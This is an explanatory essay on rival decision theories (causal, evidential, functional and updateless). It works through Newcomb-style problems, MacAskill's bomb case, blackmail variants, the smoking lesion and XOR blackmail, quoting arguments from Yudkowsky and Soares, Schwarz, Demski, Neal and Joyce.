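Many people would pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that this is because dying in the desert is vivid to imagine, or because refusing to pay feels like betraying someone who saved your life. They conclude that intuitions this sensitive to framing deserve little trust. That seems right, but it also weakens the case for paying the driver if people find paying obvious only because they imagine owing the driver gratitude.

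### Why pay?

Yudkowsky and Soares first argue from precommitment. Before her trip, a CDT or EDT agent would sign a contract that forced her to pay any driver who rescued her. They say that if it is rational to bind yourself to an act, it should also be rational to behave predictably as if you had. Binding yourself takes foresight and may cost money, and few people expect to get stranded. Some causal theorists, including Simon Burgess and James Joyce, deny that paying is rational just because it would have been rational to bind yourself to pay.

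The second argument is that a rational agent should never expect free information to make her worse off, as economists generally hold. An EDT agent facing transparent boxes violates this principle, because she would pay up to $979,000 for a blindfold. Without it, she expects $11,000. If she wears it and the predictor takes that into account, she is back in the ordinary Newcomb's problem, where she takes one box and expects $990,000. This is a good argument against EDT but a weak one against CDT, since a CDT agent takes both boxes with or without the blindfold.

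Yudkowsky and Soares think these arguments get their force from a third argument, that people who pay do better. Followers of FDT almost always find the million, and followers of CDT and EDT almost never do. They say that if CDT were correct, you might want to hide decision theory textbooks from your daughter in case she became convinced of it and ended up poorer. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill replies that the best theory for her depends on the world she lives in. If people burned followers of FDT at the stake, he would hope she followed a different theory. He adds that nobody could constantly do the calculations any of these theories requires, so the best procedure for a real person is a collection of rough rules.

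### The bomb in the left box

In MacAskill's best-known counterexample, you must take one of two open boxes. Left contains a bomb that will burn you slowly to death if you take that box. Right is empty, but taking it costs $100. A long-dead predictor put the bomb in Left if and only if she predicted that you would take Right. She left a note saying that she had predicted Right, and her error rate is one in a trillion trillion. You are the last person in the universe, so your choice can't affect your reputation or any later prediction.

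FDT recommends taking Left. If you are disposed to take Left even when you see a bomb there, there will almost certainly be no bomb, and you will save $100. Suppose death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, as in the hitchhiker problem. A policy of taking Left then costs a millionth of a trillionth of a dollar on average, while taking Right costs $100. But in this case you can see the bomb, and you could avoid it by paying $100 to take Right.

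MacAskill says that FDT violates a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs. Under this principle, an agent who is certain what situation she is in and what each act would bring should choose the act with the highest payoff. He thinks a similar principle should hold for near certainty, so he doesn't think it matters that nobody is ever completely certain.

Commenters on MacAskill's essay pointed out that paying the driver also violates Guaranteed Payoffs. The traveller knows that she is safe and that keeping the money would leave her richer. Anyone who thinks she should pay must therefore reject the principle and needs another reason for refusing to take Left. This isn't a problem for MacAskill, who doesn't think paying is the right act.

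One commenter offers a gentler example, in which a predictor invites you to bet on a fair coin. You win $2 or lose $1, but the predictor pays you for a win only if it predicts that you would have paid had you lost. If you are someone who pays when you lose, you expect to make 50 cents per bet, whereas if you follow Guaranteed Payoffs, you refuse to pay when you lose and so never collect when you win.

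In the same discussion, Demski defends taking Left by comparing a person who complains about the bomb to a gambler who took a bet at a trillion trillion to one, lost, and now calls the bet irrational. The comparison is a fair defence of the policy, but the gambler has already lost, while the person looking at the bomb can still take Right.

The traveller also differs from the person who sees the bomb, because her policy of paying makes her situation likely and she has already benefited from it. If you see the bomb and are disposed to take Left, your policy makes your situation almost impossible, and the money it saves goes to other versions of you who may never have existed. One could reasonably see this as a reason to pay the driver and still take Right. But FDT and UDT don't distinguish the cases in this way, because both compare policies only by their average results.

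It also matters what the predictor's simulation of you saw, which MacAskill doesn't specify. Dai observes that if it saw no bomb, the prediction didn't depend on how you respond to a bomb, so even UDT tells you to take Right. If it did see a bomb, you can't tell whether you are the simulation. A selfish person might then reason that she should take Right, because Left will kill her if she is real, and if she is the simulation, she is about to vanish whatever she does. Dai thinks this version of the objection succeeds against UDT as a theory for humans, because UDT can't represent that kind of selfishness.

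*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) removes the ambiguity by stipulating that the predictor considered what you would do on seeing a bomb. Under FDT, you should still take Left.

Another commenter suspects that the example relies on people's trouble with tiny chances of terrible outcomes. Most people wouldn't press a button that paid $100 and had a one in a trillion trillion chance of burning them to death, whatever decision theory they preferred. So suppose the bomb is instead a $1,000 fine and the predictor errs 1% of the time. Taking Left then costs $10 on average, and taking Right costs $99. Under FDT, someone who can see the fine should still pay $1,000 instead of $100. This is less horrifying but still strange, so the objection doesn't depend entirely on the horror.

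### When should you pay a blackmailer?

Yudkowsky and Soares also discuss mechanical blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once it is running, only a payment of $1,000 from the victim can stop it. The blackmailer runs it if and only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

CDT and EDT agents pay once the program is running, because losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. This makes them attractive targets for blackmail. An FDT agent would refuse to pay, so a perfect predictor never blackmails her.

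Now suppose the blackmailer always recognises people who would pay, but mistakes a refuser for a payer with probability e. Paying costs $1,000 every time, while refusing costs e × $1,000,000 on average, so refusing is the better policy when e is below 0.1%. At an error rate of 0.09%, refusing costs $900 on average, so an FDT agent refuses even when she is holding the letter, knows the blackmailer has made a mistake, and is about to lose a million dollars. Yudkowsky and Soares then say she pays if the error rate is 0.011%, but at that rate refusing costs only $110. They probably meant 0.11%, at which refusing costs $1,100.

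So an FDT agent sometimes pays blackmailers. If the blackmailer demands c, carrying out the threat would do L in damage, and e is the blackmailer's error rate, the agent refuses only when eL is less than c. A small demand backed by a terrible threat is therefore worth refusing only if the blackmailer hardly ever errs.

The predictor's accuracy also matters in a blackmail example from Schwarz's *On Functional Decision Theory*. You have done something that would ruin you if it became public, and a single payment of $1 to a blackmailer would keep it secret. You are sure that you will never face a similar situation again. Schwarz says you would be insane not to pay, and that it is irrelevant how your disposition affects your chances of being blackmailed, because you are already being blackmailed. If ruin costs $1,000,000, FDT recommends refusing only when blackmailers mistake refusers for payers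 less than once in a million cases. Otherwise, FDT also recommends paying. Schwarz describes his blackmailer as extremely reliable, so he and FDT's defenders do disagree, but only about predictors far better than any human. He also admits that neither side can prove its verdict from neutral premises.

Schwarz also objects that when an FDT agent imagines refusing, she mostly imagines never receiving the letter, in which case she doesn't refuse anything. "If she refused, she would refuse" is trivially true in English, so FDT can't be evaluating what would happen if she refused. He suggests that FDT's defenders talk only about supposing that FDT *returns* "refuse". This wording makes the theory clearer without changing its advice, since the published formula already intervenes on the function's output.

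### Do people who pay really do better?

Schwarz also disputes the claim that FDT agents do better, because the answer depends on what one compares. If a CDT agent and an FDT agent both stand in front of two full boxes, the CDT agent leaves with $1,001,000 and the FDT agent with $1,000,000. If both are already in the city, the CDT agent keeps her $1,000 while the FDT agent pays the driver. FDT agents do better only when one also counts how often each kind of agent gets into these situations.

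He grants that an engineer trying to build a successful agent would take this into account. But he thinks a better test of a decision theory is how well its followers do across a wide range of problems, however they came to face them. By that test, selfish CDT agents generally do better, though he adds that he can't prove it is the right test. His test holds fixed the same things that CDT does, and comparing average wealth varies the same things that FDT does, so it is not surprising that each theory does better on the test its own side prefers.

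Schwarz intends his Procreation case to be harder for FDT. A man knows that having children would make him miserable, but he would rather be miserable than never have existed. He believes that his father faced the same choice and followed FDT. If FDT returned "no children", his father might not have had him, so FDT tells him to have children. A CDT agent with the same father stays childless and is happier.

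Procreation resembles the hitchhiker case, with existing in place of being rescued and being miserable in place of paying the driver. The CDT agent exists without having to become miserable because his *father* followed FDT. If fathers and sons always followed the same theory, CDT fathers would choose not to have children, and few CDT sons would exist to enjoy being childless. Schwarz sees no meaningful statistical sense in which FDT agents do better in Procreation, but in this version they do better in the sense that more of them exist. *Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Heighn Contra Me Contra Functional Decision Theory* records a later exchange in which a defender called the case unfair to FDT, and the critic replied that people who took *his* advice were not miserable.

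Yudkowsky and Soares limit their claim about performance to "fair" problems, in which the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what she does in the problem at hand. They do so because someone can always invent a problem that rewards a bad theory. For example, alphabetical decision theory recommends whichever option comes first in the alphabet, and it does well if a predictor pays people for following it. Newcomb's problem is different, they say, because the predictor responds only to whether you take one box, whatever your reason.

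Schwarz replies that a causal theorist wouldn't call Newcomb's problem fair, because the outcome also depends on what is already in the box. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that they can't define fairness precisely. For instance, a game might punish anyone who acts the same way as a copy of an FDT agent. An FDT agent always loses this game, but others might win. The game seems unfair, even though the punishment depends only on what the player does.

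In *Binding and pre-emptive binding in Newcomb's Problem*, Schwarz adds a case called Newcomb's Revenge. The demon puts $1,000,000 in the opaque box if she finds that you would take both boxes in the original Newcomb's problem, and otherwise leaves it empty. Everyone should take both boxes in the Revenge. People who would one-box in the original then get $1,000, and people who would two-box get $1,001,000. Yudkowsky and Soares's definition excludes this case because the payoff depends on what the agent would do in a different problem. Schwarz thinks the exclusion is arbitrary, since a demon rewards a disposition in both the original and the Revenge.

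Which disposition earns more depends on how common the two demons are. If both demons are infallible, one-boxing is the better disposition as long as the Revenge makes up slightly less than half of the cases. An FDT agent who expected the Revenge to be more common, and knew that its demon was examining her response to Newcomb's problem, would take both boxes there too. So the Revenge is a problem for FDT agents who didn't expect it, much as No-mega is for a UDT agent who expected only Omega. One commenter replied to Schwarz that people constantly judge each other's trustworthiness, and that demons who punish trustworthiness are rare. Schwarz doubts that everyday cases support FDT, because real people also care about integrity and about each other.

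### A good disposition and a bad act

MacAskill prefers to evaluate dispositions and acts separately, using what he calls global CDT, which applies CDT to acts, characters, rules or anything else. On this view, the traveller should *be* a person who pays, because such people get rescued, but the act of paying is still irrational. He compares this to chess, where checkmate determines who wins, but players do better by following rules of thumb than by thinking only about checkmate. He concludes that FDT isn't really a rival to CDT, because FDT describes a good decision procedure and CDT is the standard for which acts are right.

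A traveller who adopts this disposition will pay the driver, as an FDT agent would. She and the FDT agent disagree only about whether to call the payment rational. Demski objects that distinguishing these levels doesn't remove the tension between them. He thinks the best procedure should follow the best policy, and the best policy should lead to the best acts. If CDT and EDT agents could choose a procedure for future problems, they would often choose FDT over their own theories, while an FDT agent would keep FDT.

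*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory* suggests that a causal theorist can get FDT's practical advice by making a "great commitment" now to do whatever it would have been good to have committed to earlier. In the city, she considers paying irrational in itself, but she pays out of loyalty to her past self. The post argues that global CDT can't match this in a counterfactual mugging with a deterministic coin, because once you know that the coin landed tails, no disposition you could have had is worth anything in a world where it landed heads. The post says it is an empirical question whether a real person could keep the commitment with a bomb in front of her.

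Schwarz says that a person who binds herself to pay turns her future self into an automaton, so she makes no decision when she reaches the cash machine. He is fairly sympathetic to the idea that an ideally rational agent needs the ability to bind herself, but he denies that it makes paying a rational *choice*.

He gives a more general reason in *Dynamic Causal Decision Theory*. He argues that you can't choose a whole plan now because you don't directly control your future acts, which are like the acts of another person. The opposing view, that a rational agent carries out the plan she chose, is called resolute choice. His example comes from Arif Ahmed. You first face a Newcomb's problem in which the transparent box is empty and the opaque one contains $100 if the predictor expected you to take one box. Then you bet on whether the prediction was accurate. If you bet that it was, you win $25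 or lose $75. If you bet that it wasn't, you win $75 or lose $25.

| Plan | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| One box, bet on accurate | $125 | −$75 |
| Both boxes, bet on inaccurate | $175 | −$25 |

The second plan pays $50 more in either column. Schwarz still thinks you should follow the first, because its choice at each stage is better given what you do at the other stage. Ahmed argues that this undermines the usual case for two-boxing, which relies on the principle that you shouldn't choose something when you know an alternative would have paid more. Schwarz answers that the principle applies only to what you can control at one time. His position is consistent, but it means that a CDT agent may knowingly follow a plan that does worse than another plan in every case.

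Schwarz also suggests that someone who wanted to build successful agents could change what the agents care about instead of how they decide. A CDT agent with enough pride will refuse blackmail, and one who would feel more than $1,000 worth of shame at breaking her promise will pay the driver. This may explain why people pay the driver but take both boxes in the transparent Newcomb problem, since few of us feel that we owe a predictor anything. But it changes the question, which was about a purely selfish traveller, and it assumes that shame can be measured in dollars.

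### Putting the agent into the problem

In his comments on MacAskill's essay, Demski proposes that anyone describing a decision problem should specify how agents get into it, and then judge agents by how well they do in the whole set-up. MacAskill's description of Bomb begins with the bomb already in front of you, but it also includes the predictor's error rate, which makes sense only if other outcomes were possible.

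Demski developed this idea in 2026. He distinguishes a decision point, which consists of an agent's state of mind and her available acts, from a decision problem, which is a process that takes a whole decision procedure as input and returns a result. The process can ask the procedure what it would do in various situations, but it can't read the procedure's source code. For the hitchhiker, the process would go like this:

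1. Ask the procedure whether it pays on reaching the city.
2. Give the driver the true answer with probability 0.99, and otherwise the opposite answer.
3. If the driver expects payment, put the traveller in the city, run the procedure again and subtract $1,000 if it pays.
4. If the driver doesn't expect payment, leave her in the desert.

A procedure that pays gets $989,010 on average and one that refuses gets $10,000. A causal theorist who says the traveller should keep her money is evaluating only the choice in step 3.

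This approach also makes fairness more precise. A process that can't read source code can't punish an agent merely for using FDT. But it can still run Newcomb's Revenge, because the demon only needs to know what the agent would do in another situation. Demski also requires the agent's beliefs to match what happens in the problem, a condition that matters more for the smoking lesion.

A traveller who is already in the city might object that she wants advice about what to do now, not about how to design a procedure. Demski answers that an agent is a collection of decisions with a shared purpose, so good advice shouldn't lead those decisions to undermine each other. Refusing to pay in the city defeats the aims the same person had in the desert. This argument is persuasive for someone who cares equally about her life at both times, but less so in Bomb, where taking Left defeats nearly every purpose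 the person still has.

MacAskill objects to judging acts by a prior at all. Suppose you once expected to prefer avocado sandwiches to hummus, but have since tasted both and prefer hummus. He thinks that if you judged by your prior, you would have to choose avocado. Demski replies that the best policy by your prior is to choose whichever sandwich you turn out to prefer, which is now hummus.

Demski concedes that UDT's need for a prior is a disadvantage. CDT and EDT agents need only the beliefs they have when they choose, while a UDT agent also needs a prior that the decision problem doesn't supply. In the hitchhiker, almost any sensible prior leads a UDT agent to pay, because the driver only has to be right slightly more than half the time. Taking Left in Bomb requires far more confidence in the predictor. If death is as bad as losing $1,000,000, and a UDT agent's prior gives even a 0.03%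 chance that the predictor was guessing at random, then taking Left costs about $150 on average and taking Right costs about $100, so the agent takes Right.

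## What do the theories say about the smoking lesion?

In the smoking lesion problem, a lesion causes both a love of smoking and cancer, while smoking itself is harmless. The question is whether an agent should treat the statistical link between smoking and cancer as a reason not to smoke. Yudkowsky and Soares take the case from the philosopher Brian Skyrms. In their version, 99% of people with the lesion get a fatal lung cancer, compared with 1% of everyone else. The agent can't find out whether she has the lesion. Smoking is worth $1,000 to her, however long she lives, and avoiding the cancer is worth $1,000,000.

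### Newcomb's problem under other names

Gibbard and Harper saw that the probabilities for Newcomb's problem will serve here too, once the labels change.

| Newcomb's problem | Smoking lesion |
|---|---|
| Disposed to take one box / both | No lesion / lesion |
| Take one box / both | Refrain / smoke |
| Predictor expects one box / both | No cancer / cancer |
| Opaque box full / empty | Alive / dead |

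An EDT agent therefore calculates the same expected values as before, $990,000 for refraining and $11,000 for smoking, and she refrains. The relabelled table assumes that everyone with the lesion smokes and nobody else does, which is more than the story requires, but she would also refrain if the link were much weaker. Because the lesion raises the risk of cancer by 98 percentage points, refraining has the higher expected value whenever smokers are more likely than abstainers to have the lesion by more than about 0.1 percentage points.

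A CDT agent can also reuse her causal graph. She gains $1,000 by smoking whether or not she has the lesion, so she smokes. An FDT agent needs a new graph, with no arrow from her decision function to the cancer.

### When the urge brings the bad news

Many defenders of EDT deny that it recommends refraining. If the lesion works by making people love smoking, the agent should be able to notice that she wants a cigarette. Suppose she does, and 90% of people with that urge have the lesion. Her chance of escaping cancer is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.99 = 10.8%. As long as the lesion influences smoking only through the urge, her choice gives her no further evidence about the lesion, and her chance stays at 10.8% whether or not she smokes. Refraining is then worth $108,000 and smoking is worth $109,000, so an EDT agent who has noticed her urge should smoke.

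Philosophers call this the tickle defence, where the "tickle" is the urge. An agent may not always feel this urge, so Ellery Eells proposed a more general "metatickle". *Metatickles and Death in Damascus* (2023) explains that, for Eells, the act gives no further evidence about the lesion because the agent can anticipate her own choice. The same reasoning leads Eells's agent to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, so this defence answers the smoking lesion objection to EDT, but the agent misses out on the million.

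It also assumes that the lesion affects choices only through the agent's beliefs and desires, and that she knows what these are. Bas van Fraassen questioned the first assumption by imagining a gene that affects whether an intention to smoke leads to smoking. Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT, answers that the agent is then really choosing whether to *try* to smoke, and trying is not evidence of the gene. *Realistic Newcomb Problems*, a commentary on Ahmed's book, accepts that answer but doubts the second assumption, since it finds no good reason why a rational person must have full information about her desires. That doubt seems fair, because people often learn what they want by seeing what they do.

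In *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, Neal (2026) suspects that the tickle defence is too clever. Nearly everyone thinks you should smoke in this case, but he doubts that the evidence an urge provides is their reason. They may simply be reasoning causally, with the tickle added afterwards to keep causation out of the explanation.

### Two utility functions and one body

Yudkowsky and Soares model an agent who doesn't know her own desires. The lesion changes what people value. People with it have the utility function U_S, which values smoking at $1,000, and everyone else has U_R, which values it at −$1. The agent uses one of these functions to evaluate her options but can't tell which.

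An agent with different values runs a different decision function, so the graph has two decision nodes. Let s be what FDT returns for an agent with U_S, and r what it returns for an agent with U_R. Then:

- Act = s if she has the lesion
- Act = r if she doesn't

Take an agent who in fact has U_S. Let p be the probability she gives to having the lesion and q the probability she gives to r being "smoke". She intervenes on s. No arrow runs from s to the lesion, so p stays the same. Her chance of escaping cancer is worth $10,000 with the lesion and $990,000 without it, which gives:

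- smoke: p($10,000 + $1,000) + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)
- refrain: p × $10,000 + (1 − p)($990,000 + q × $1,000)

Everything cancels except p × $1,000, so smoking is better by that amount, or $200 if a fifth of people have the lesion. The gain is multiplied by p because s moves her body only if she has the lesion. Otherwise r controls it, and changing s makes no difference. For an agent with U_R, the same calculation makes smoking worse by (1 − p) × $1, so she refrains, and the true value of q is zero.

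An FDT agent might notice that smoking has the higher expected utility and infer that she must have U_S, and therefore the lesion. Her p then rises to 1 and her gain from smoking rises to $1,000, so she still smokes. An EDT agent who made the same inference would switch from refraining to smoking. FDT's advice therefore doesn't depend on the model's strange assumption that the agent doesn't know whether she has U_S.

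### Where does the lesion enter the program?

UDT can't be applied until someone specifies how the lesion affects the agent's program. Suppose the lesion causes an urge to smoke that is part of the program's input. The agent then uses her prior to compare policies. If a fifth of people have the lesion, smoking when she feels the urge is worth 0.2 × $11,000 + 0.8 × $990,000 = $794,200, and never smoking is worth $794,000. The difference is $200, as in the FDT model, because her prior chance of feeling the urge is only one in five. An updateless EDT agent reaches the same result, provided that her choice of policy is not itself evidence about the lesion.

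But the lesion might also affect the program, making people more likely to adopt the smoking policy. Suppose 30% of those who adopt it have the lesion, compared with 10% of those who adopt a policy of never smoking. An updateless EDT agent conditions on each policy and expects $696,300 from smoking and $892,000 from never smoking, so she never smokes. The tickle defence doesn't apply, because she doesn't condition on the urge. In the version of FDT that MacDermott and colleagues define, the agent intervenes on her decision rule instead. This doesn't change the probability of the lesion, so she smokes.

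UDT could recommend either smoking or abstaining, because Dai leaves open whether "if the program returned this" is a conditional or a counterfactual. An agent who can read her own source code might also see how the lesion has changed it. She would then learn nothing new from her choice. This would be a metatickle available to programs but not to humans.

### What if everyone follows the same theory?

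Eells objected that the problem looks contrived when written out in full, because the agents have to choose without knowing their own desires. Yudkowsky and Soares agree, and add that the problem is even more unfair to EDT than people suppose. If an EDT agent lives among other EDT agents, none of them smoke, so smoking can't be correlated with the lesion and the probabilities in her model are false. For those probabilities to be true, she has to live among people who decide differently from her, without knowing that they do. Yudkowsky and Soares call the problem "badly confused" and advise philosophers to abandon it. *Smoking Lesion*, a page on the Alignment Forum, also calls the usual statement of the problem needlessly confusing and suggests replacing it with a version about the parasitic disease toxoplasmosis.

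Universal abstinence wouldn't be stable either. Once smoking is no longer evidence of the lesion, an EDT agent who would enjoy it has no reason to abstain. If the people who love smoking then start, the correlation returns, and so does the reason to stop.

Demski's 2026 work on decision problems generalizes this complaint. He calls a problem calibrated for a decision procedure if the agent's probabilities match what happens when the procedure runs. Anyone can put any procedure into the transparent Newcomb problem and see what the predictor does. Demski argues that the smoking lesion is different, even for CDT, because a CDT agent who knows that CDT agents smoke must either disbelieve the statistics or believe they don't apply to her.

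That argument assumes that every CDT agent enjoys smoking. In the two-utility model, CDT and FDT agents smoke exactly when they have the lesion, so the statistics hold for them and fail only for EDT agents.

Demski thinks it is fair to compare two procedures on a problem that is calibrated for both. If a problem isn't calibrated for a procedure, he usually counts that in the procedure's favour, since a procedure can't make a mistake in a situation that never arises. David Lewis rejected requirements of this kind because he wanted decision theory to advise people with imperfect self-knowledge too. Demski replies that such people can still learn how they behave by watching themselves, and that this is enough for the tickle defence.

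It also matters whose beliefs must be accurate. When the predictor in the transparent Newcomb problem imagines an agent looking at a full box, the imagined agent is wrong about the box. Demski's preferred definition, observation calibration, allows this. A stricter definition requires the imagined agent to know that she may be imaginary, which rules out many of the cases that make updatelessness attractive.

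Sjölander also judges theories by what would happen if a whole population followed them, for instance because schools taught them. By that standard, it would be a mistake to persuade everyone in the original lesion problem to give up smoking, because just as many people would have the lesion and those who love smoking would lose the pleasure. He proposes personal decision theory and shows that it is optimal by this standard under certain assumptions.

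Under personal decision theory, an agent should maximise her model of her *own* counterfactual utility, whereas Sjölander defines CDT by the average effect of an act across the population, as the agent models it. The difference matters in his version of the lesion problem, where smoking may cause cancer in some people. If smoking would cost one person in ten $19,000 and give everyone else $1,000, the average effect would be a loss of $1,000, so under CDT as he defines it, everyone should refrain. Under personal decision theory, a woman who knows she would gain should smoke.

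Most causal theorists would probably tell her to smoke too, since they let an agent condition on what she knows about herself. The observation term in Yudkowsky and Soares's CDT formula does this. So the new theory may be closer to ordinary CDT than its name suggests. Applying Sjölander's standard to Newcomb's problem also requires deciding whether the schooling comes before or after the prediction, which is close to what one-boxers and two-boxers already disagree about.

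### A letter about termites

Yudkowsky and Soares prefer to test EDT with XOR blackmail, a case from Soares and Fallenstein. ("XOR" is the logician's term for "exactly one of the two".) A homeowner hears a rumour that her house has termites, which would cost her $1,000,000. An honest and infallible predictor finds out whether the rumour is true and predicts how she would respond to a letter demanding $1,000. It sends the letter if exactly one of these is true:

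- she has no termites and will pay
- she has termites and won't pay

She receives the letter, which explains this rule. An EDT agent reasons that if she pays, she has no termites and loses only $1,000, while if she refuses, she has termites and loses $1,000,000. So she pays. But the letter has no effect on whether she has termites. Let t be the probability of termites before any letter arrives. Someone who would refuse loses t × $1,000,000 on average. Someone who would pay loses that plus another (1 − t) × $1,000, because she gets the letter and pays whenever she has no termites. If t is 1%, the refuser loses $10,000 on average and the payer loses $10,990.

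Neither defense of EDT from the smoking lesion works here. The agent still pays even if she knows her desires perfectly and knows that she is going to pay. Her beliefs are also accurate, because the predictor sends letters by the stated rule whatever theory she follows. She refuses only if she is already certain that she will refuse, because then she can't condition on paying. The philosopher James Joyce objects that EDT can't be the right theory of choice if someone else has to work out the best act first and convince the agent that she will do it.

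CDT and FDT agents both refuse, but they disagree about what would have happened if they had paid. If the house has termites, the CDT agent says that she would still have received the letter and lost another $1,000, which means an infallible predictor would have made a mistake. The FDT agent says that the letter would never have come.

An updateless EDT agent also refuses to pay, because under her prior a policy of paying costs money and is no evidence about termites. XOR blackmail is therefore a good argument against EDT agents who update on the letter, but it doesn't show that conditioning on one's choice is wrong in general.

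Yudkowsky and Soares's cosmic ray problem has the same limitation. It resembles Demski and Garrabrant's example of the agent who always takes the left path. An EDT agent who nearly always takes $1 instead of $100 sees taking the $100 as a sign that a cosmic ray has hit her and that she needs a $1,000 check-up, so she takes the $1. But if she conditioned on a *policy* of taking the $100, she would learn nothing about rays, so she would take the $100.

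### From the lesion to the predictor

The smoking lesion separates FDT from updateless EDT only if the lesion affects how people decide. Neal describes a world where it does. Everyone there wants to smoke but wants much more to avoid cancer. Long ago, people wrongly believed that smoking was a sign of cancer but not a cause. Some smoked anyway, and others refrained. Researchers later found that smokers did get cancer more often, but a trial that assigned smoking at random found no effect. Interviews found no difference in beliefs or desires between smokers and non-smokers. The remaining explanation is that something both causes cancer and inclines people towards a decision rule, such as CDT, that leads them to smoke.

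Eells and Ahmed both dismissed this possibility. Ahmed argued that a realistic lesion would also make people smoke if they had never heard of the correlation, and CDT and EDT give those people the same advice. Neal replies that one can just as easily imagine a world where everybody has heard of it. Eells held that a common cause can't affect which rule a *rational* person uses. Neal answers that fifty-seven years of argument about Newcomb's problem show that careful people can be wrong about decision theory for decades.

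There is no urge to notice in this world, so EDT seems to tell people not to smoke. Neal thinks they should smoke, and offers a test. Suppose you could pay a small sum to learn whether you have the lesion. An EDT agent would pay and then smoke whatever the answer was, which Neal finds clearly irrational. Ahmed, discussing a similar test for Newcomb's problem, says that an agent faces a different problem after she learns the answer, because her act is no longer a sign of anything. That reply is consistent, but she still pays for information when she knows that either answer will lead her to the same act.

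Neal's next step is an "impersonal" Newcomb's problem. The predictor fills everyone's opaque box if most people in the population would take one box, and nobody's box otherwise. Participants know that the share of one-boxers is either R or 1 − R, where R is above one half, but not which. If you think both are equally likely and consider yourself typical, then after taking one box you should believe that most people do the same with probability

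0.5R / (0.5R + 0.5(1 − R)) = R

EDT therefore recommends taking only one box when R is above 0.5005. But all the opaque boxes have the same contents, so two-boxers always leave with $1,000 more than one-boxers, and the usual objection that one-boxers end up richer doesn't apply.

The last step is Newcomb's problem with a predictor who sorts people into categories. In one of Neal's examples, the participants come from a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, and the predictor may be using church membership or bowling scores. Such a predictor is realistic, and Neal thinks you should take both boxes for the same reason that you should smoke. He makes an exception for a predictor who simulates your thoughts in detail, because you might then be the simulation. If you think you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real participant, and would want the real participant to be rich, taking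 one box has an expected gain of ½ × $1,000,000 − ½ × $1,000 = $499,500 even under CDT.

| Problem | CDT | EDT | FDT, according to Neal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lesion affects desire | smoke | smoke, if she notices the urge | smoke |
| Lesion affects decision rule | smoke | refrain | smoke |
| Impersonal Newcomb | both boxes | one box | unclear |
| Newcomb, prediction by category | both boxes | one box | unclear |
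| Newcomb, prediction by simulation | one box | one box | one box |

Neal says an FDT agent should smoke in both lesion problems, because other people who share her decision function have no influence on her cancer. He leaves open what she should do when the predictor bases its prediction on categories. If she takes both boxes, she ends up as poor as a CDT agent, and FDT loses one of the main arguments for it. If she takes one, she has to imagine that the earlier participants whose choices the predictor studied had also chosen differently, which he finds extravagant.

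FDT's answer ought to depend on how many of those people reason as she does. Suppose that in the impersonal problem 40% of people take one box, and another 20% run her decision function and currently take both. If that function returned "one box", a majority would take one box and everyone's box would be full, so she should take one. If only 5% of people run her function, most people would take both boxes whatever it returned, so she should take both. She can then attribute her empty box to other people's choices, much as a smoker with cancer can attribute it to the lesion. Causal theorists have given the same kind of explanation for the original Newcomb's problem since the 1970s.

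Neal adds that FDT may be unnecessary in the cases where it most clearly applies, since a CDT agent who might be a simulation also takes one box. This argument requires the simulation to be conscious, and he admits he can't tell whether a predictor could model someone's decision function accurately without creating a conscious being. A predictor could avoid creating one if the participant were a simple program, by proving what the program would return without running it. Neal sets artificial participants aside because he thinks Newcomb's problem is about how humans should choose, but FDT's inventors had such participants in mind.

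## Where do these theories need value to be a single number?

Agents who follow CDT, EDT and FDT can share a utility function and still disagree about whether to smoke and whether to pay the driver, because they expect different results from the same options. Yudkowsky and Soares give all three theories the same expected utility formula, with a real-valued utility U for each outcome. The theories differ only in how they interpret the formula's "if".

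### Forecasting and ranking

An agent can carry out this calculation in two steps:

- **Forecasting:** for each act, output or policy, work out how probable each outcome would be.
- **Ranking:** use the forecasts to pick an option.

FDT uses logical counterfactuals only to forecast outcomes. When an FDT agent supposes that her function returns "one box", she gets a table of outcomes and their probabilities, with a 99% chance of a full box and a 1% chance of an empty one. The table doesn't include how good a full box is, so its outcomes could have lists of values or no values at all. She uses the real-valued U and the rule "pick the largest" only when she ranks the options.

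*Higher-Order Decision Theory* (Hedges, Oliva and colleagues, 2015) describes a similar split for decisions in general. A context is a function from choices to outcomes, and a selection function takes the whole context and returns the set of acceptable choices. Maximising a number is one selection function among many. For someone booking a flight, the context might map each flight to its price and number of stops, and the selection function might return every flight that no other flight beats on both.

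In these terms, CDT and FDT agents use different contexts with the same selection function, so they can still disagree when neither values outcomes with a single number. Suppose the opaque box in Newcomb's problem holds either 100 units each of health and wealth or nothing, and the clear box holds one unit of each. With a 99% accurate predictor, an FDT agent expects (99, 99) from taking only the opaque box and (2, 2) from taking both, so one-boxing Pareto-dominates. A CDT agent who thinks the opaque box is full with probability p expects (100p, 100p) from taking only that box and (100p + 1, 100p + 1) from taking both, so two-boxing dominates for her, and neither agent needs to know how much health is worth in wealth.

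### What FDT borrows from Joyce

Yudkowsky and Soares support their use of a real-valued U with a representation theorem, a proof that anyone whose preferences obey certain axioms can be described as maximising expected utility. Joyce (1999), in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*, starts from two rankings. One compares how likely things are under different suppositions, and the other compares how desirable they are. An agent might, for example, prefer a picnic on the supposition that it stays dry to a film on the supposition that it rains. From seven axioms about these rankings, Joyce derives two functions:

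- P(X ‖ C), the probability of X on the supposition that C
- u, a real number for each fully specified outcome

The value of a prospect under a supposition is then the average of u, weighted by P. The axioms fix P completely and fix u except for its zero point and unit, as with a temperature scale.

The theorem puts few conditions on supposition. P must obey the laws of probability under each supposition, C must have probability 1 on the supposition that C, and P(X ‖ C) can't be lower than the probability of X and C together. Ordinary conditional probability meets these conditions, and so do the causal alternatives. Joyce concludes that EDT and CDT share an account of value and differ only in the perspective from which an agent should evaluate her acts. Yudkowsky and Soares add FDT as a third perspective, in which her suppositions must also respect logical dependence.

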